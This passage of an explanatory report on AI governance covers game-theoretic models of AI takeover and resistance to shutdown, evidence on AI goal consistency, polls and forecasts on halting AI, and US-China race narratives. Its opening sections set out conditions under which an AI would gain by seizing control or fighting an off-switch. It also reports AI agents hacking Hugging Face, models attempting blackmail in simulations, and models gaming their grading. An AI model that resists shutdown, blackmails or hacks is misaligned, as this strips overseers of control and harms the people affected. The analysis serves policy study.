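| 5% | 82 |

Saklakov concludes that peace is unstable if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because people who know this will try to shut it down first. People might also shut down a harmless AI if they couldn't tell it was harmless.

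This complicates the policy of making sacrifices to keep the ability to halt AI, because an AI with its own aims might see that ability as a threat. The formula, though, depends on how likely people are to use the off-switch. A reliable switch that people used rarely, and only for reasons announced in advance, would give an AI less reason to fight than an unpredictable one. But people may find it hard to promise restraint, because they could become more frightened later. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), a reply to Saklakov, raises this difficulty and suggests that an AI with a credible route to independence beyond human control would have less reason to fight early. That might give people more time for oversight, but in Mohseni's model the AI's independence also eventually removes people's protection.

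Saklakov assumes a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, an AI facing a 1% risk at each step would need at least a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. Saklakov also assumes the AI gains nothing by waiting. An AI that was growing stronger might hold back even when it should act according to the formula, unless it expected people to stop it soon.

### Whether current AI systems fit these models

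The models of bargaining and war assume that AI systems act as if they have lasting goals, and most of these models treat AI as a single party. They do not require AI systems to be conscious or to have a government. Goldstein's analysis would cover a swarm of identical agents, or even loosely coordinated systems fighting something like a guerrilla war.

Some recent behaviour comes close to this. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, hundreds of them picked up their goal, hacking the site, from another AI agent rather than from a person, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes simulations in which leading models with conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail or tried to leak private information. These cases show that AI systems can pursue goals nobody intended, and that many can pursue the same one, but not that they would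 keep those goals for months or use them to bargain with people.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent AI's mistakes are. They gave models the same science questions, coding tasks and safety questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. A model with a consistent wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a confused one should fail in different ways. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their failures varied. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected. This inconsistency is a poor match for the patient strategist Saklakov describes.

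But these tests used models from 2025, which are much weaker than today's. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and sometimes less consistent on hard ones, so the effect of further progress is unclear. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers made the errors more consistent, which suggests a group of copies could act more coherently than one copy.

Later evidence still points to weak long-term goals in AI agents. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents remain prone to distraction, accumulated errors and gradual changes in their goals. In Saklakov's model, a goal that might not last has the same effect as impatience. With a 1% chance of shutdown at each step and no losses from a takeover, the AI gains by seizing control only if its goal has more than about a 91% chance of surviving each step. Nobody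 knows how long a step should be in practice, so we can't tell how close current agents are to that threshold.

For now, the main resistance to a halt would probably come from the people who own and use AI. The two-period example already applies to them, because it doesn't require AI to have its own goals. Governments may struggle to tell when the models of war also begin to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure an AI's goals.

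## How beliefs about inevitability form and change

Copeland's theory depends on what leaders expect, and leaders often misjudge which way power is moving. A government making decisions about AI needs the same kind of forecast, but AI has surprised most forecasters.

### How leaders misjudge decline

German leaders probably exaggerated their country's decline in 1914. The political scientist William Wohlforth showed in 1987 that statesmen across Europe rated Russia's power very highly by the eve of the war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg reportedly doubted whether it was worth planting trees on his estate outside Berlin, because the Russians would be there in a few years. But in August 1914 a single German army destroyed a Russian one at Tannenberg while most German troops were fighting in the west. Russia left the war in March 1918, giving up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. German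 planners had counted Russia's fast-growing army and railways but had given less weight to its government's struggle to supply the troops it already had.

The size of their mistake is hard to judge because the war interrupted Russia's growth. A preventive war destroys much of the evidence about whether it was necessary. A halt to AI would have the same drawback, since nobody would find out whether the models it prevented would have been dangerous.

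Leaders also tend to focus on visible events with dates, which make a slow trend look like a deadline. An essay in The American Interest describes how Russian railways and a French conscription law alarmed Berlin, and how the Two-Ocean Navy Act of 1940, an American shipbuilding programme, alarmed Tokyo. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who knew the car factories of Detroit and the oil fields of Texas, rightly warned that Japan could not win a naval race with the United States. Japan's leaders judged the trend correctly and still chose a war that ruined their country within four years.

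Britain made the opposite mistake around 1900, when it underestimated its relative decline. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing fell from about 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913. Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) describes how British officials assessed trade, finance, the navy and the army separately, often with crude measures such as the number of battleships. When the politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned in 1903 for tariffs to halt industrial decline, his opponents could reply that British trade was still growing. This was true, but other countries were growing faster.

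People could make both mistakes about AI. Test scores, like the Russian railways, come with dates and numbers, so people can easily overestimate what they mean for power. A gradual loss of influence to automated institutions has no such measure, and people could overlook it as easily as they did Britain's decline.

### Three beliefs that people run together

When people call AI inevitable, they may mean any of three things:

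- **AI will keep improving.** This is a forecast about technology and investment.
- **Nobody can stop it.** This is a judgement about chips, inspections and politics.
- **Humans will lose control.** This depends on what AI systems want and how much they still need people.

A person can hold one of these beliefs without holding the others. Scher and colleagues expect AI to keep improving under present policies, but they think governments could stop that, so they designed a treaty. LeCun expects great progress but thinks people will stay in charge.

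Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will keep improving unless people stop it, sees a 60% chance that people won't stop it, and sees a 40% chance that humans will lose control if it does keep improving. The chance of losing control by this route is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%. A person who treats the three beliefs as one may be 90% sure that humans will lose control.

"Nobody can stop it" can mean that governments lack the means or that they won't use them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found both meanings in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. William Dally of Nvidia was talking about means when he told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone could get the algorithms and send software anywhere. Senator Richard Blumenthal was predicting a lack of will when he said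 of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the other. Better chip tracking would partly answer Dally's objection, since software still needs hardware to run on, but it would not persuade Blumenthal that governments would use the tracking.

### Resignation or a rush to act

Leach argues that talk of inevitability made senators less willing to restrain AI. If nobody can stop progress, there is no point in opposing it, and legislators can skip the difficult work of deciding what to allow. Leach also points out a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules might stall it. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI could release AI gradually or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once,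 but he didn't include not building it as an option.

Leach's study can show what people said at the hearings but not whether their statements changed anyone's mind. Blumenthal, at least, had not given up on regulation. Within two months of dismissing a pause, he joined Senator Josh Hawley in proposing that developers of advanced AI should need a licence.

The same belief has led other people to act. The congressional commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 also assumed that someone would build very capable AI, and concluded that the United States should do so first.

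Whether people give up or hurry depends largely on whether they think action can still work. Suppose several governments agree about how fast AI is improving. Each is certain that it will lose control of AI unless it stops AI, and judges that trying to stop it would be a tenth as bad as losing control. Trying is then worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of success. A government that puts the chance at 5% gives up, and one that puts it at 30% acts. One that expects the chance to fall from 30% this year to 5% next year has reason to act at once.

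A government that thinks AI can't be stopped may race to build the most powerful AI first if it expects the winner to benefit and keep control of the AI. If it expects humans to lose control whoever wins, racing would gain it only some extra time in the lead. The belief that humans will lose control can therefore weaken the case for racing, even for a government that believes progress is unstoppable.

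Doubts about whether others will act can also be self-fulfilling. If two rivals each expect the other to race, both race, and each then has evidence that its pessimism was correct.

### What the public and experts expect

Many Americans want to stop very capable AI but expect companies to build it anyway. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. The survey defined superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. 67% expected someone to develop it, and 23% expected something to prevent it. Yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe, and 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

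People who scored well on a quiz about current AI were more likely to expect superhuman AI (77%, compared with 54% of low scorers). They were also more worried, and 79% of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, published the results, and respondents read a description of the dispute before answering. The 23% also includes people who thought technical limits would prevent superhuman AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many believed that governments could stop it.

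Other polls also find that most people want AI to slow down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% thought the pace too fast, 19% thought it about right, and only 2% thought it too slow. The advocacy group Public Citizen lists an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down, while 76% felt that people needed to keep up with it. Many people must have agreed with both statements, wanting AI to slow down but preparing for it not to.

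Public confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was already low and has barely changed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which 36% thought the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023, a drop that could easily be chance. The expectation of harm has grown much faster. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

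Foreign-policy experts are pessimistic about governments too. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gathered between April and June 2026. On a scale where 100 meant common, enforced rules in all major countries by 2035, the average answer was 32. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. The sample came from the council's members and partner institutes. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America, and of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to opinion in the American foreign-policy establishment, but not in Beijing.

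Forecasters on the site described in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* also considered a treaty unlikely. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would both join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. These forecasts measure what people think governments will do, and none of these surveys asked whether governments could stop AI if they chose to.

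### How well people have forecast AI

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that advances company leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

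Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He says he had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace, and that he had misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%.

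Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is less critical of forecasters, finding that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close to the actual results.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
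| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 (Epoch AI's respondents) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks, end of 2025 (Epoch AI's respondents) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking test, end of 2025 (Epoch AI's respondents) | 62% | 82% |

None of these forecasts was much too high, and the largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics and longer periods. Todd's only possible overestimate was the yearly revenue of leading AI companies, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment. The record therefore gives good reason to expect AI to keep improving quickly, but much weaker reason to expect people to lose power at the same speed.

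Experts and superforecasters have revised their views of AI's importance slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares a panel's ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040, given in April and May 2026, with its ratings from nine months earlier. The ratings use a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than a point.

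Before the survey closed, AI had almost reached the panel's end-of-year forecast on a narrower question, the length of software tasks it can complete. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

The panel also estimated when AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did happen, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Even a government that trusted these dates would have to plan for a much earlier one, because the experts gave a one-in-four chance, on the same condition, of 2039 or earlier.

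*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters' predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, will arrive. Forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. If beliefs about AI follow the latest models this closely, a government could lose interest in a pause when progress is slow and panic when it is fast, even though the long-term danger has hardly changed.

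### Whether there is an AI race

The idea of a race with China does much to make AI look unstoppable, because it implies that any country that slows down will hand the lead to another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has criticised this story for years. His 2018 paper with Cave, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the story of a race from an actual race and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Since the story alone could have these effects, talking about a race may help start one.

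Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas took hold among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would dominate for good. Anyone who accepted all three would see little point in waiting. The Biden administration tried to hold China back by restricting its access to chips.

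*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the story is also used politically against regulation within both the United States and China, and that it reduces international efforts to vague statements of principle. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race," argued that America should beat China through innovation and avoid European-style rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that AI companies benefit from the story because it brings them government support and makes the present course look inevitable.

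But companies can profit from a true story, and the case for real competition is strong. Chinese developers are close behind American ones, and smugglers have taken great risks to supply China with chips. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, including China's ambition to lead the field. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a spiral in which American controls push China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan, and China's response leads Washington to tighten the controls.

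The best evidence suggests that China and America are competing over chips, markets and military uses of AI. The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is weaker, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear bent on doing so. An agreement is therefore still possible, because two countries can compete to sell AI and still agree not to build systems that neither could control. But the spiral described by Rhodium Group could prevent one. If China decides that America is trying to cripple it permanently, it will have more reason to seek the decisive advantage that Washington already fears.

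### Whether the race story changes public opinion

Americans' views on the AI race depend on how pollsters ask about it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a contest for dominance. But respondents rated the importance of American leadership without having to give anything up for it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll that made voters choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI.

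*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference for rules, although a campaign by artists and musicians commissioned the poll. Together, these results suggest that fear of China does not decide most voters' views on AI rules. It may matter more to officials, who would have to answer for falling behind.

Few experiments have tested whether hearing the race story changes people's minds, which polls cannot show. Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from 2018. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a short article or none, then asked them about military AI and cooperation with China. One article called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk to warn that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third paired this warning with Stephen Hawking's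 appeal to use AI for everyone's benefit.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The call to stay ahead of China changed little, perhaps because all the participants, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the effect of the arms race story itself. It is also old, and it concerned weapons and surveillance more than a loss of human control.

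Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on claims that AI is unstoppable. A good one would tell some people that nobody can halt AI and tell others how governments have restrained earlier technologies. It would measure their support for a pause and their belief that a pause could work. Without that evidence, Leach's argument that talk of inevitability makes people resigned remains plausible but unproven.

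### What changed in 2026

President Trump's statements about the danger of AI changed quickly in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

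Trump had moved from dismissing the danger to saying that someone should manage it. His view of the race changed much less. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his acceptance of guardrails still depended on China. A leader who thinks this way might accept joint limits with Beijing but would be unlikely to accept limits on America alone.

A Chinese essay that month made joint limits look slightly more plausible. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway AI improvement could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). An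 essay commits China to little, so it is weak evidence of what China would give up, but it does count against the claim that Chinese leaders ignore the danger.

American voters provided more direct evidence against the belief that nobody can hinder the growth of AI. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. In polling that RealClearPolling described earlier in the year, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their main concern, and 21% named job losses. Builders may move to friendlier towns, but the voters still hindered AI's growth in dozens of places.

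Researchers' warnings also became more urgent. In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that because training rewards models for high scores, they learn to game the grading instead of learning to help people. Such a short deadline could prompt listeners who think governments can still act to hurry, and lead those who don't to conclude that it is too late.

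The polls described here all date from before September, so it is unknown how much any of this changed public opinion. Trump's critics, Chinese officials and people living near data centres were responding to different things, so a single explanation for the year's changes would probably be wrong.

### What could change beliefs next

A successful pause, a failed one, a serious incident and a stall in progress should each affect different beliefs.

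| Event | AI will keep improving | Nobody can stop it | Humans will lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep a verified pause for a year | Little change | Much weaker | Weaker |
| A pause collapses | Little change | Stronger | Stronger |
| AI causes a serious incident | Little change | Depends on the response | Stronger |
| Progress stalls for a long time | Weaker | Little change | Weaker |

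Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that rivals can keep to a lasting pause. If they can, a one-year trial has an 80% chance of success, and if they can't, it has a 20% chance. The government should then raise its estimate to 50% if the trial succeeds and lower it to about 6% if it fails. A short, limited pause could therefore be a valuable test, but a badly designed one might discredit the idea for years. A collapse over an unrelated war, such as the war in Ukraine, during which Russia suspended its part in New START, would be much weaker evidence against verification than the discovery of a secret data centre.

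More than 70% of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey thought that a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent international rules, and about as many said the same of a binding treaty. Only 9% expected an accident to have little effect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters think AI will more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. But the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 led to no treaty, so the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey may be overestimating how strongly governments would respond to anything short of a disaster. An accident could also make an agreement harder to reach if the United States and China blamed each other for it. More than half of the surveyed experts expected a conflict between the two countries to fragment the rules further.

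A stall in AI progress would give governments more time to set up inspections and rivals less to gain by cheating on a pause, but voters and officials might also stop caring about the problem. The forecasters who pushed back their dates in 2025 had to reverse themselves within months, and a government that had dismissed its inspectors during a quiet year could not rebuild its capacity to act that quickly.
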